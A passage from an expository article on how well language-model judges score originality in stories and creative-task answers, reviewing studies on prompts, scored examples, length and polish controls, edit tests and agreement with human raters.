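- "Surprising Ideas" told the judge to assess how original and unexpected the idea was, and to put unusual insights ahead of conventional ones.
- "Creative Strategist" told the judge to favor ideas that were unique, unexpected and unforgettable.
- "EQ Benchmark", adapted from a creative writing test, listed eight criteria. One was being interesting and original, and the others included writing quality, coherence and following instructions.

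Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and a pair counted as a tie if its choice changed. Bhat and colleagues turned the choices into rankings with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each writer a strength θ such that

P(writer i beats writer j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − θⱼ)))

The human raters placed the strongest and weakest writing models about 0.45 apart, so the strongest would beat the weakest only 61% of the time.

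Bhat and colleagues describe the judges' rankings under the Surprising Ideas prompt as "broadly similar" to those under Creative Strategist. The only consistent change was that Llama 3.1 rose on insights. The table shows the Spearman correlation between each judge's ranking of the 16 writers and the human ranking.

| Category | Judge | Creative Strategist | Surprising Ideas | EQ Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
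| Ideas | Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.482 | 0.359 | 0.238 |
| Ideas | GPT-4o | 0.432 | 0.326 | 0.353 |
| Ideas | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.321 | 0.247 | 0.241 |
| Wild ideas | Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.597 | 0.597 | 0.629 |
| Wild ideas | GPT-4o | 0.409 | 0.409 | 0.565 |
| Wild ideas | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.338 | 0.265 | 0.300 |
| Insights | Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.309 | 0.321 | 0.329 |
| Insights | GPT-4o | 0.168 | 0.218 | 0.521 |
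| Insights | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.129 | 0.041 | 0.144 |

Changing the judge's instructions from Creative Strategist to Surprising Ideas lowered agreement with people in five of the nine rows, raised it in two and left it identical to three decimals in two. The identical figures suggest that the rankings of wild ideas barely changed, though they could also be a copying error.

The prompts were too similar to show whether the judges ignored the instruction. Creative Strategist already rewards the unexpected, so a judge that followed both it and Surprising Ideas would produce similar rankings. All three system prompts also came with the same final question, "Which response better answers the brief?", which asks about overall fit rather than originality. A fairer test would compare a prompt that rewards only originality with one that rewards only craft, and would change the final question to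 match. The EQ Benchmark prompt comes closest to a craft prompt, and GPT-4o's agreement with people on insights was 0.521 under it, compared with 0.218 under Surprising Ideas.

Even that difference may be due to chance. With 16 writers, two unrelated rankings will correlate beyond about ±0.5 one time in 20, and only five of the 27 figures in the table are higher than 0.5. The human ranking is also uncertain, because the writers were close in strength.

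The human votes don't measure originality, either. The professionals had no rubric and chose the response they preferred, presumably based partly on how well it suited the brand. A judge that ranked originality perfectly could still disagree with them. Preference and originality probably overlap most for wild ideas, where the brief asked for something strange, fresh or provocative. Claude 4 Sonnet's agreement with people was highest there under all three prompts. The benchmark therefore shows that these judges are poor substitutes for marketing professionals, but it gives only weak evidence on whether they can separate originality from quality.

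### Adding scored examples

Evaluators often add a few scored examples to the prompt to show the judge how to use the scale. Laverghetta, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *How do Humans and Language Models Reason About Creativity?*, tested how this affects originality scores. They used students' solutions to engineering problems, such as helping people with learning impairments retain information. At least three experts had already rated each solution for originality, and the study treated their ratings as correct.

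Laverghetta and colleagues asked new raters for an originality score and for scores on three facets of originality: uncommonness (few people would propose the solution), remoteness (it is far from everyday ideas) and cleverness (it is insightful or witty). Half of the raters first saw three example solutions to the same problem, scored 1, 3 and 5 for originality. The raters were 72 people with science or engineering degrees and two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini.

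Examples barely changed how well the people agreed with the earlier expert ratings (0.44 without, 0.47 with), but they raised one model's agreement from 0.60 to 0.74 and the other's from 0.67 to 0.76.

The models' facet scores also became less distinct when the prompt included examples. For people, the correlations among originality and its facets stayed between 0.45 and 0.67 with or without examples. For the models, these correlations were already higher without examples and rose significantly when examples were added. For GPT-4o mini, facet correlations with originality reached as high as 0.99. The increase was generally smaller for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

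A judge can get better at rating originality while losing the ability to distinguish its parts, because agreement with people on originality depends only on the originality score. The table gives invented ranks for five solutions, from 1 (lowest) to 5 (highest).

| Solution | People: originality | People: cleverness | Judge without examples: originality | Judge without examples: cleverness | Judge with examples: originality | Judge with examples: cleverness |
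|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 4 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Without examples, the judge's ranks correlate with people's at 0.8 for originality and 0.9 for cleverness, and its two sets of ranks correlate with each other at 0.7. With examples, the judge matches people's originality ranks exactly but repeats them for cleverness. Agreement on originality therefore rises to 1.0, agreement on cleverness falls to 0.5, and the correlation between the judge's two sets of ranks rises to 1.0. An evaluator who checked only originality would see an improvement. Laverghetta and colleagues compared the models with the earlier ratings of originality, so their agreement figures couldn't have detected a loss of this kind.

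The examples may have had this effect partly because they made the scores less noisy, which raises every correlation, including those among the facets. Less noise can't be the whole explanation, though. If the errors in two scores are independent, their correlation can't exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities, so a correlation of 0.99 requires two nearly noiseless scores that measure nearly the same thing. If the errors aren't independent, the scores are merging, as we would expect from anchoring.

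The other reason is that the examples were scored only for originality, so they showed the judge what a 1, a 3 and a 5 look like for originality but gave it no guidance on cleverness. The prompt then asked for all four scores in one response, with originality first, so the judge had a well-calibrated originality score in its context when it scored the facets. The study didn't combine examples with separate calls, so it can't show how much of the merging came from the examples and how much from the joint prompt.

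All three facets are supposed to be parts of originality, so some overlap is expected, and the experiment doesn't directly test originality against quality. Cleverness comes closest to such a test because, under the prompt's instructions, clear solutions score higher on it and unclear ones lower, and even a common solution can score high if its presentation is clever. A judge that gives the same score for originality and cleverness may therefore be mixing presentation into originality.

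Examples scored on both dimensions might avoid the problem. An evaluator could show the judge the academy story with a 2 for originality and a 5 for quality, and the lost-property story with the scores reversed. Laverghetta and colleagues say they didn't have time to vary the examples, so their study doesn't test this idea.

### Writing a prompt for an originality score

Scoring each dimension in a separate call is the safest choice because it stops the judge from copying one score into the next, though it won't necessarily make the scores more accurate. In Rao and Callison-Burch's comparison, separate calls cost about 1.8 times as much as whole-rubric prompts for GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, even though the number of requests rose by a much larger factor.

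The definition of originality should be detailed and stay the same throughout an evaluation. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026), detailed definitions of the criteria made judges much less sensitive to how the rest of the prompt was worded, though they barely improved the judges' ability to tell good texts from bad. When Sunkavalli had 11 judges rescore essays with a paraphrased rubric, the ranking of the judges by leniency stayed nearly the same for the Portuguese rubric (a Kendall coefficient of 0.89) but changed considerably for the English one (0.56). If an evaluator rewords the definition partway through a project, originality scores may rise because of the new wording rather than the texts.

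A wider scale can reduce the kind of ties that made the scores in the study by Tutone and colleagues hard to interpret. When Stureborg and colleagues moved GPT-4 from a 1–5 scale to a 1–10 scale, its average agreement with experts rose from 0.339 to 0.428. Agreement fell to 0.383 on a 1–100 scale, because GPT-4 mostly used scores between 70 and 100 and favored round numbers such as 90.

The order of the options on the scale also affects scores, so evaluators should vary it. Xu and colleagues listed the descriptions of the five possible scores in ten orders, so that each score appeared in each position equally often. An unbiased judge would pick each position 20% of the time. On the short stories, Gemma-3-27B picked whichever score came last 29.3% of the time and whichever came first only 13.9% of the time, while GPT-OSS-20B favored the first. Averaging over orders raised the correlation with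 human ratings by about 0.075 for two of the six judges on the stories, but had no detectable effect for Qwen3.5-9B. Random orders worked as well as balanced ones, and three orders gave about two-thirds of the benefit of ten. Evaluators who score several dimensions in one prompt should vary the order of the dimensions too.

The most useful check is to replace the name and definition of originality in the prompt with those of quality, keep everything else the same, and see whether the ranking of the texts changes. Rankings also shift between runs of the same prompt, so the evaluator needs to run the originality prompt twice for comparison. If the two originality runs correlate at 0.92 and the originality and quality runs correlate at 0.90, changing the instruction has almost no effect on the ranking. If the originality and quality runs correlate at only 0.50, the judge is at least responding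 to the instruction.

Replacing "originality" with a close synonym, such as "novelty", should barely change the judge's ranking. If the ranking changes as much as it did with "quality", the judge is reacting to wording rather than meaning. A judge that passes both the "quality" and synonym checks still needs to be compared with human originality ratings.

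## Experiments that change the text's length, polish or sense

A researcher can also keep the question fixed and edit the text. Correcting the tense slips in the lost-property story leaves its idea as unusual as before, so its originality score shouldn't change. Replacing the forgotten years with forgotten umbrellas should lower the score. Comparing two versions of one text avoids a problem with correlations, where original texts may also differ from derivative ones in length, polish and subject.

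### Cutting answers down to the core idea

The most detailed evidence on length comes from the Alternate Uses Task, a creativity test that asks for unusual uses of a common object. People usually answer in a few words, while models tend to add an explanation, so the models' answers are more elaborate even when the ideas are no better.

*The Effect of Idea Elaboration on the Automatic Assessment of Idea Originality* (Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues, 2026) compared answers from 81 psychology students with answers from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that is now old. The students had three minutes each to name uses for a shoe and for a fork, in Italian. GPT-4o got the same instruction in 81 separate chats. It produced 3,548 of the 4,813 valid answers, about 44 per chat, compared with about 16 per student.

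Two trained raters, who didn't know where the answers came from, scored the originality of each one from 1 to 5. They considered its uncommonness, remoteness and cleverness, the same three facets that Laverghetta and colleagues used. Three automatic scorers then rated the same answers:

- OCSAI (Open Creativity Scoring with Artificial Intelligence) began as a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that its developers trained further on 27,217 answers to this task and the ratings people had given them.
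- CLAUS (Cross-Lingual Alternate Uses Scoring) is a smaller language model that its developers trained in the same way on 136,621 answers in 12 languages.
- GPT-4o had no extra training and received the same instructions as the human raters.

Domanti and colleagues split the students into a more creative and a less creative half by average originality, and repeated the split for each automatic scorer using that scorer's own ratings. They also had the scorers rate a second version of the answers, cut down to the core idea. The cuts changed most of the students' answers only slightly, for example from "as small bag" to "small bag". The table shows the average ratings after conversion to a 1–5 scale.

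| Scorer | Full answers: GPT-4o | Full answers: less creative students | Full answers: more creative students | Core ideas: GPT-4o | Core ideas: less creative students | Core ideas: more creative students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 1.99 | 1.96 | 2.11 | not scored | not scored | not scored |
| OCSAI | 2.87 | 2.62 | 2.70 | 2.77 | 2.46 | 2.80 |
| CLAUS | 3.31 | 2.96 | 3.09 | 3.02 | 2.95 | 3.10 |
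| GPT-4o | 3.49 | 2.37 | 3.07 | 2.06 | 2.04 | 2.78 |

On the full answers, all three automatic scorers put GPT-4o above the more creative students, while the human raters put it below them. On the core ideas, all three scorers put the more creative students above GPT-4o, although OCSAI's difference was only marginally significant.

When the explanations were removed, GPT-4o's rating of its own answers fell the most, from 3.49 to 2.06. Its ratings of the students' answers fell by about 0.3, so its own answers lost about 1.1 points more. OCSAI and CLAUS lowered their ratings of GPT-4o's answers by only 0.10 and 0.29. GPT-4o, the scorer without special training and the usual kind of model judge, was therefore by far the most sensitive to the extra words.

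Elaboration explains the preference for GPT-4o's full answers better than self-preference, which is what Domanti and colleagues call it. CLAUS is built on a model that doesn't write text, so it has no style of its own to prefer. GPT-4o stopped favoring its own answers once their explanations were cut. But the cuts also removed most of GPT-4o's characteristic phrasing, so a preference for its own style may still have played a part.

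OCSAI's scores correlated with the human raters' at 0.59 on the students' answers alone, but at only 0.28 on all the answers, including GPT-4o's. A scorer that agrees well with people about human writing may therefore agree much less when model-written text is included.

### Problems with the core-idea test

The human raters never scored the shortened answers, so the experiment can't show whether the automatic scorers became more accurate or just gave lower scores. Elaboration may have influenced the raters too, perhaps by making an idea seem cleverer. If the raters would also have scored GPT-4o's core ideas lower, part of the drop in the automatic scores matches human judgment. Domanti and colleagues suggest testing this in future work.

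Also, 94% of the human scores were exactly 2, so the human ranking of the three groups depends on about 290 of the 4,813 answers. Thirteen of the students' 1,265 answers scored 4 or higher, compared with six of GPT-4o's 3,548, so a student's answer was about six times as likely to reach that range. This is decent evidence that the students had more of the rare, excellent ideas, but the scores are almost no help in judging which of two ordinary answers is more original.

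Shortening an answer can also remove some of its originality. One of the more creative students suggested using a fork as a bridge for ants in an anthill. A bridge is a fairly dull use for a fork, and the anthill makes it original. Whoever trims the answer has to decide how much detail belongs to the idea, and a model's long explanation may also contain details that make its idea original.

A less obvious problem is that each automatic scorer's "more creative" students are the ones that scorer rated highest, so their lead over GPT-4o is partly a result of how they were selected. Even if all 81 students were equally original, the top half would score above average by chance. GPT-4o's 81 chats were not split in the same way.

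A fairer comparison uses all the students. The published averages allow an estimate if each half of the group counts equally, but it is only approximate because the halves may have given different numbers of answers.

| Scorer | GPT-4o's lead over the average student, full answers | GPT-4o's lead over the average student, core ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Human raters | −0.05 | not scored |
| OCSAI | 0.21 | 0.14 |
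| CLAUS | 0.29 | about 0 |
| GPT-4o | 0.77 | −0.35 |

Seen this way, cutting the answers reversed GPT-4o's preference and removed CLAUS's, but OCSAI kept about two-thirds of its preference for the machine.

### Other ways to control for length

This estimate helps reconcile two earlier studies that Domanti and colleagues describe and that seem to disagree. Tang and colleagues compared answers people wrote with ChatGPT's help to answers that pairs of people wrote together. OCSAI overrated the ChatGPT-assisted answers relative to human raters, but its preference for them shrank significantly when the researchers controlled for character count. Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Generative artificial intelligence models outperform students on divergent and convergent thinking assessments*, cut the models' answers down to their core ideas. For example, one model's proposal to fill a shoe with sand,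 pebbles and a tiny rake became "Portable Zen Garden". OCSAI still rated the answers from all three models above the students'.

An advantage can shrink without disappearing, so these findings don't necessarily conflict, although Domanti and colleagues say they contrast. In their own data, GPT-4o's advantage over the average student also seems to have shrunk but remained with OCSAI. Their finding that students do better depends on comparing GPT-4o with the better half of students, while Arora and colleagues compared the models with all students.

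*AI is Misled by GenAI* (2025) supports this reading with more models. The researchers took seven models' answers to a modified version of the task and reworded them to be less verbose while keeping the core ideas. They then scored both versions, along with answers from 30 people, using OCSAI, CLAUS and two tools that measure semantic distance.

Semantic distance is how far apart two texts are in meaning. A program represents the object and the answer as vectors and calculates 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them. For a shovel and the answer "fling tennis balls for a dog to chase", the angle is 68 degrees, the cosine is 0.37 and the distance is 0.63. An unusual use should be further from the object than a common one.

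The models' answers scored higher than people's by a median effect size of 1.46 before rewording and 0.80 after. Effect size here is the difference in average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average model answer beat about 93% of human answers before rewording and about 79% after. So wording accounted for a little under half of the gap. The rest could reflect better ideas, or features of the models' style that survived the rewording.

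Length controls on three sets of answers therefore reduced the machine advantage but did not remove it in most comparisons with people as a whole. The main exception is GPT-4o as a judge, the scorer most like the judges people use to evaluate stories and essays.

### Damaging one quality at a time

Features other than length can also affect unrelated scores. In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested many of them by damaging texts in one specific way at a time. They started with 1,000 good texts, mostly summaries and paraphrases, and used GPT-4 to make 18 damaged versions of each. Judges then scored the original and damaged versions on 11 criteria, such as grammar, coherence and whether the text contradicted its source.

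A spelling mistake should lower a text's grammar score but not change its score for contradictions. Forty annotators checked expectations like this one on a sample of the edits, and when given detailed definitions, they agreed with the researchers 94.4% of the time.

The table shows how far the scores of GPT-3.5, the main judge, fell on average on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Damage | Grammar | Coherence | Simplicity | Informativeness | No contradictions |
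|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 3.65 | 1.16 | 1.30 | 0.61 | 1.22 |
| A fact that conflicts with the source | 2.78 | 2.91 | 2.54 | 2.52 | 3.68 |
| Uncommon phrases | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Sentences in the wrong order | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

The second row is the most striking. One edit changed a summary about a man who doesn't know which tablet to buy so that it said Apple is the best brand. The new sentence is grammatical, yet edits like this lowered the grammar score by an average of 2.78 points. All the scores fell by similar amounts, which looks very much like a halo effect, where one serious fault leads the judge to mark everything down.

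Spelling mistakes had a more graded effect and lowered scores most on the criteria they actually affect. The misspellings were also severe, with five in three sentences in the published example, so one or two would probably lower scores much less. The uncommon phrases mostly affected simplicity, as they should. Putting sentences in the wrong order barely changed even the coherence score. The judge therefore lowered some scores that should have stayed the same and barely changed one that should have fallen.

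GPT-4 was more reliable than GPT-3.5 at lowering the scores that should have dropped, but worse at leaving the others unchanged. Prometheus, an open model trained specifically to judge text, was the worst at both.

Hu and colleagues also tried to fix the problem with instructions. They told the judges to rely only on the given criterion, had them list the relevant faults before scoring, had them check their evaluation afterward, and defined the other criteria for contrast. Some of these helped a little, but none had a generally significant effect. The pattern persisted even when the prompt contained no criterion, so Hu and colleagues attribute it to the models' default way of evaluating text. This is a reason to doubt that a carefully worded originality prompt can remove the influence of polish.

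All three judges are very old, and newer ones may do better. Hu and colleagues also left out subjective criteria such as interestingness, and their 11 criteria didn't include originality. But if the same thing happens with originality, the lost-property story would lose originality points for its tense slips, and the academy story would gain some for its clean sentences.

### Literary nonsense

Errors lower scores they shouldn't affect, and impressive-sounding words may raise scores without improving the text. Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, tested the effect of such words on OpenAI's models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, according to *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP in The Star.

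Heilig started with a plain text about a man who walks down a street in the rain and sees a surveillance camera. He then wrote increasingly far-fetched variations, adding references to the body, film noir atmosphere and technical jargon, and asked the models to rate each one out of 10 for literary quality. The most extreme versions were nearly meaningless, and one contained the phrase "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum". The models consistently rated the nonsense higher, including with reasoning turned on.

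The experiment has no human ratings, and the word "nonsense" is Heilig's own judgment. Some readers of experimental poetry might also prefer the strange version to three flat sentences about a man in the rain. Henry Shevlin, an AI researcher at the University of Cambridge who wasn't involved, told AFP it wasn't clear to him that people are so different. The news report gives no average scores, so it's hard to tell how much higher the nonsense scored. The research hasn't been peer-reviewed.

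Heilig asked about literary quality, so his results don't directly concern originality scores. But the nonsense has unusual wording and no original idea, so a judge that gave it a high originality score would be wrong.

These results seem to conflict with those of Tutone and colleagues, whose judge gave higher scores to stories with more predictable wording. The two studies used different judges and questions, which may be enough to explain the difference. Or judges may respond to signs of literary style, such as atmospheric nouns and grand abstractions. The unpredictable wording in Reddit stories probably comes partly from typos and clumsy phrasing, which don't have that style. A useful control would be to put the plain text's ordinary words in random order. If that scored low while the literary nonsense scored high, the high score would be due to style rather than oddness.

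Repeating the experiment requires new phrases, because a model that recognizes the old ones may score them differently without judging other nonsense any better. After Heilig published a similar test in August 2025, he noticed GPT describing some of his phrases as a "literary experiment", and he suspects that someone at OpenAI had modified the chatbot to recognize them.

As well as affecting literary scores, nonsense changed the models' evaluations of an argument when Heilig added it to the text, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse.

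### Edits that change the property in question

So far the edits have mostly left the property in question alone, and the fault lay in judges that reacted anyway. A judge can also fail by not reacting when the property changes. Chen and colleagues, whose judges had to decide whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence, measured both kinds of failure with two probabilities:

S = P(the verdict stays the same, given an edit that shouldn't change it)

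R = P(the verdict changes, given an edit that should change it)

A judge that always gives the same verdict has S = 1 and R = 0, and a judge that changes its verdict after every edit has S = 0 and R = 1. Neither judge is useful, but averaging S and R gives both a score of 0.5. Evaluators therefore need to report S and R separately.

A judge that switches its verdict more readily will catch more real changes but also raise more false alarms. To compare judges fairly, Chen and colleagues had each one give a graded score, then set the cut-off between verdicts so that S was at least 0.90 for every judge.

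| Judge | S | R |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.917 | 0.561 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 0.906 | 0.447 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.968 | 0.408 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.958 | 0.309 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.906 | 0.245 |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 0.979 | 0.168 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.979 | 0.093 |

GLM-4.7 Flash and Llama 4 Scout were the two worst at detecting real changes, but a study that tested only stability would have ranked them highest. These are small, cheap models, so the best current judges may detect more. Some judges may also have detected changes too small to push their scores past the cut-off.

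The edits that should have changed the verdict either widened a claim's scope, for example from one river basin to all basins, or made the claim more confident, for example by deleting "may". Annotators agreed about equally well on both kinds (0.90 and 0.89), but the judges caught 38.3% of the scope edits and only 26.2% of the confidence edits, and all seven judges did better on scope. Detection rates for specific types of edit ranged from 44.5% for stronger quantifiers (such as "some" to "all") to 21.0% for deleted hedges. So a judge's response to one kind of edit is a poor guide to its response to another, even when people find both changes equally clear.

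Chen and colleagues also planned to include edits that lengthened a sentence, by padding it or adding detail, without changing its claim. They dropped both kinds because annotators' agreement that the claim was unchanged was only 0.69 for padding and 0.40 for added detail, below the minimum of 0.75 set in advance. One cause was that the model writing the edits used filler such as "as is well known", which adds a claim the evidence doesn't support. With a filter for such phrases, the share of edits that most annotators thought had changed the claim fell from 67.4% to 10.9%, in batches of 46.

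Even then, one annotator thought that 32 of the 46 edits changed the claim, while the other two almost never thought so. They disagreed about whether describing something more precisely changes what a sentence says about it. The core-idea test has the same problem, because someone has to decide whether the anthill is part of the idea or just detail. If careful annotators can't agree on this for single sentences about science, it is probably impossible to change a story's length without changing anything else, and researchers should have people score the long and short versions.

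### An edit test for originality

None of these experiments changed a text's originality while keeping everything else about it the same. A simple experiment could do this with the lost-property story. A writer would produce one version with the original idea and one with an ordinary idea (the clerk returns umbrellas), each in both rough and polished prose. People and the judge would then score all four texts for originality. The numbers in the table are invented.

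| Version | People | Judge D | Judge E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten years, rough prose | 4.6 | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| Forgotten years, polished prose | 4.7 | 4.4 | 4.1 |
| Umbrellas, rough prose | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Umbrellas, polished prose | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.9 |

The effect of the idea is the average score of the two forgotten-years versions minus that of the two umbrella versions. The effect of polish is the average score of the two polished versions minus that of the two rough ones. In people's ratings, the idea adds 2.75 points and polish adds 0.15. In Judge D's ratings, the idea adds 1.9 points and polish 0.2, so Judge D separates the two about as people do, though less sharply. In Judge E's ratings, the idea adds 0.3 points and polish 1.8, so its originality score mostly measures quality.

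People need to score every version because the edits may have unintended effects. Polishing a story can make its idea clearer, so it seems more original to a reader who had missed the point. The ordinary version may also be duller, which makes it worse as well as less original. If people's quality ratings drop sharply when the years are replaced with umbrellas, a judge could pass the test by scoring quality alone, and the writer needs to find an ordinary idea that makes an equally good story.

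The experiment needs more than one story and more than one kind of edit. Chen and colleagues found differences between edits, which suggests changing the idea in several ways, such as replacing the premise, giving the story a stock ending, or swapping an unusual narrator for a familiar one. Length could be a third factor, with two versions that people have also scored.

A ceiling effect can also spoil the test. If a judge gives the rough version of the original idea the top score of 5, it can't score the polished version any higher, so polish will appear to have no effect on its scores.

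## Agreement with human readers on stories and other creative writing

Edit tests need people to score every version of a text, which is expensive. Most studies of creative writing therefore use existing texts and test convergent validity, meaning how well a judge's scores agree with readers' scores. Few also check whether the judge's originality score agrees with readers' quality ratings. The results depend heavily on who the readers are.

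### The Torrance Test of Creative Writing

In 1966 the psychologist E. Paul Torrance published a test of creative thinking that scores people on fluency, flexibility, originality and elaboration. Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues (2023), in *Art or Artifice?*, adapted it to fiction. They asked eight writers and writing teachers how they would assess a story, and condensed the 126 suggestions into 14 yes-or-no questions. Five of these are about craft, such as pacing, coherence and whether the ending feels earned (the test files them under "fluency"). Another six cover flexibility and elaboration. Three are about originality:

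- Theme: would an average reader get a unique and original idea from the story?
- Thought: is the story free of clichés?
- Form: does the story show originality in its form?

The researchers summarised the plots of 12 New Yorker stories in one sentence each and had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 write a story from each summary. This gave 48 stories, four per plot, so the originality ratings can be used to compare what different writers did with the same premise. Ten new experts (writing teachers, literary agents and writers with fine-arts degrees) rated the stories without knowing who wrote them. Three experts answered all 14 questions about each story. The table shows the pass rates for six of the tests.

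| Test | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1.3 | The New Yorker | Agreement among experts (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 22.2% | 33.3% | 55.6% | 91.7% | 0.27 |
| Pacing | 8.3% | 52.8% | 61.1% | 94.4% | 0.39 |
| Ending | 8.3% | 19.4% | 33.3% | 91.7% | 0.48 |
| Original thought (no clichés) | 2.8% | 44.4% | 19.4% | 91.7% | 0.40 |
| Original theme | 0% | 19.4% | 11.1% | 75.0% | 0.66 |
| Original form | 2.8% | 8.3% | 0% | 63.9% | 0.41 |

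The experts separated originality from craft to some extent. Claude's stories did better than GPT-4's on coherence, pacing and endings but worse on all three originality tests. One expert wrote of a Claude story, "While the piece avoids overused expressions, its ideas and themes are hackneyed."

Kappa measures how much raters agree on yes-or-no answers beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

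Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The experts' kappa averaged 0.49 on the three originality tests and 0.36 on the five craft tests, so their judgments of originality were no more subjective than their judgments of craft. The large difference between the New Yorker stories and the others makes agreement easier on both kinds of test.

The same three models then judged the stories, reasoning step by step before each answer, and the researchers compared their answers with the majority of the three experts. Average kappa over the 14 tests was 0.02 for GPT-3.5, 0.04 for GPT-4 and −0.01 for Claude, which is close to chance agreement. The models agreed with the experts slightly more on originality than on craft. Their average kappas were 0.11, 0.13 and 0.12 on the originality tests and 0.01, −0.03 and −0.14 on the craft tests.

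The highest kappa was GPT-4's 0.31 on clichés. With 48 stories, a kappa can easily differ from zero by 0.14 by chance, and the largest of 42 such kappas would be about 0.31 even if every judge answered at random. But all three judges were above zero on clichés, so there may have been a little real agreement.

A judge that passes every story gets a kappa of 0, even when many of its answers are right. If the experts pass 16 of the 48 stories on a test and the judge passes all 48, they agree on a third of the stories, but kappa is 0 because that is no more than the agreement expected by chance. Five of GPT-4's 14 kappas are 0 to the precision given, possibly because it passed every story on those tests.

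These judges are several generations old, so their results are mainly of historical interest, but the study's design has a weakness that newer judges don't fix. The researchers did not measure how much the 14 tests overlap, and each expert answered all of them about one story before reading the next, which invites a halo effect. They recommend this procedure because experts agreed more on the number of tests a story passed (a correlation of 0.69) than on most single tests. The procedure suits an overall creativity score, but not a separate originality score.

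### Comparing each story with a reference

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Creativity Evaluation for Large Language Models*, got better results from the same test by giving the judge something to compare each story with. Their method has four steps:

1. The judge reads a model's story next to a reference, the New Yorker story with the same plot, without knowing who wrote either.
2. It writes a short analysis of both on one of the 14 tests, then says whether the model's story is significantly better (+2), slightly better (+1), the same (0), slightly worse (−1) or significantly worse (−2).
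3. It repeats the comparison with the stories in the opposite order.
4. The story passes the test if the two scores add up to −2 or more.

A story rated slightly worse than the New Yorker story in both orders therefore passes, while one rated slightly worse in one order and significantly worse in the other fails. The final score is the number of tests passed.

Li and colleagues compared the resulting rankings with the experts'. Pairwise accuracy is the share of story pairs that the judge puts in the same order as people do.

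| Judge | Accuracy, direct questions | Accuracy, with a reference | Spearman, direct questions | Spearman, with a reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.14 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4o | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2-72B | 0.58 | 0.61 | −0.12 | 0.22 |

The evidence for this improvement is limited. Each plot has three model stories and so three pairs, making 36 in all, and every accuracy in the table matches a whole number out of 36. Going from 0.64 to 0.75 means getting 27 pairs right instead of 23. Li and colleagues also chose the pass mark of −2 by trying four values on these same stories. The other three gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet correlations of 0.20, 0.37 and 0.30, all above the 0.14 from direct questions but well below the 0.49 from −2.

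The reference may not be the most important part of the method. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the correlation was 0.45 with the analysis step but no reference, and 0.42 with a reference but no analysis. With Qwen2-72B, the reference on its own gave a correlation of 0.00. So a good part of the gain comes from making the judge write down its reasons before rating.

The method also worked without retuning on a second set of stories, which is better evidence. Models wrote these stories about a fight between Ignatius J. Reilly, the hero of the novel *A Confederacy of Dunces*, and a pterodactyl. Qwen2-72B's accuracy on them rose from 0.72 to 0.78. Creativity was only one of the ten dimensions rated, and the others included readability, spelling and grammar, and humor.

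The main limit of the result for originality is that both sets of figures come from totals in which originality is a small part (three of the 14 tests in one case), so a judge could reach 0.75 by recognising craft alone. Li and colleagues don't report accuracy for the originality tests separately. There is no exact figure for human agreement to compare with the 0.75, because the experts' 0.69 correlation covers all 48 stories, including the New Yorker ones that nearly everybody preferred, and experts probably agree less about which of three weak stories is best.

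The judge's accuracy depends heavily on the reference story. With Qwen2-72B as judge, accuracy was 0.69 when the references were GPT-4's stories, 0.61 when they were the New Yorker's, and 0.28 when they were GPT-3.5's. Li and colleagues recommend references that are good and fairly close in quality to the texts under test. That advice may backfire for an originality score, because a reference chosen for its quality could lead the judge to score quality instead. A polished but derivative reference, such as the academy story, would probably be more useful.

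### Short Persian texts

*CLIN* has the clearest comparison of originality and quality, though its texts are very short. It uses 200 Persian texts on love, friendship, longing, hope and despair, 100 by ordinary people and 100 by GPT-3.5. Many are a single sentence, such as "The sea of my heart is overflowing with the waves of your eyes" (translated). Five graduate students, all native speakers, rated every text from 1 to 3 on six dimensions, and seven language-model judges answered the same questionnaire. The judges included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are newer than those in the Torrance studies but no longer current.

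Attractiveness, the closest measure to quality here, is the harmony between word choice, rhythm, imagery and tone. Idea fluency is the number of distinct ideas in the text. The table shows the Spearman correlation between judges' and people's ratings, averaged over the seven judges. It also shows the reliability of the students' average rating and the square root of that reliability, which is roughly the highest correlation a judge could reach given the noise in the students' ratings.

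| Dimension | Human texts | Model texts | Reliability of human ratings | Rough ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originality | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| Idea fluency | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| Elaboration | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Creativity | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| Emotion | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.42 | 0.64 |
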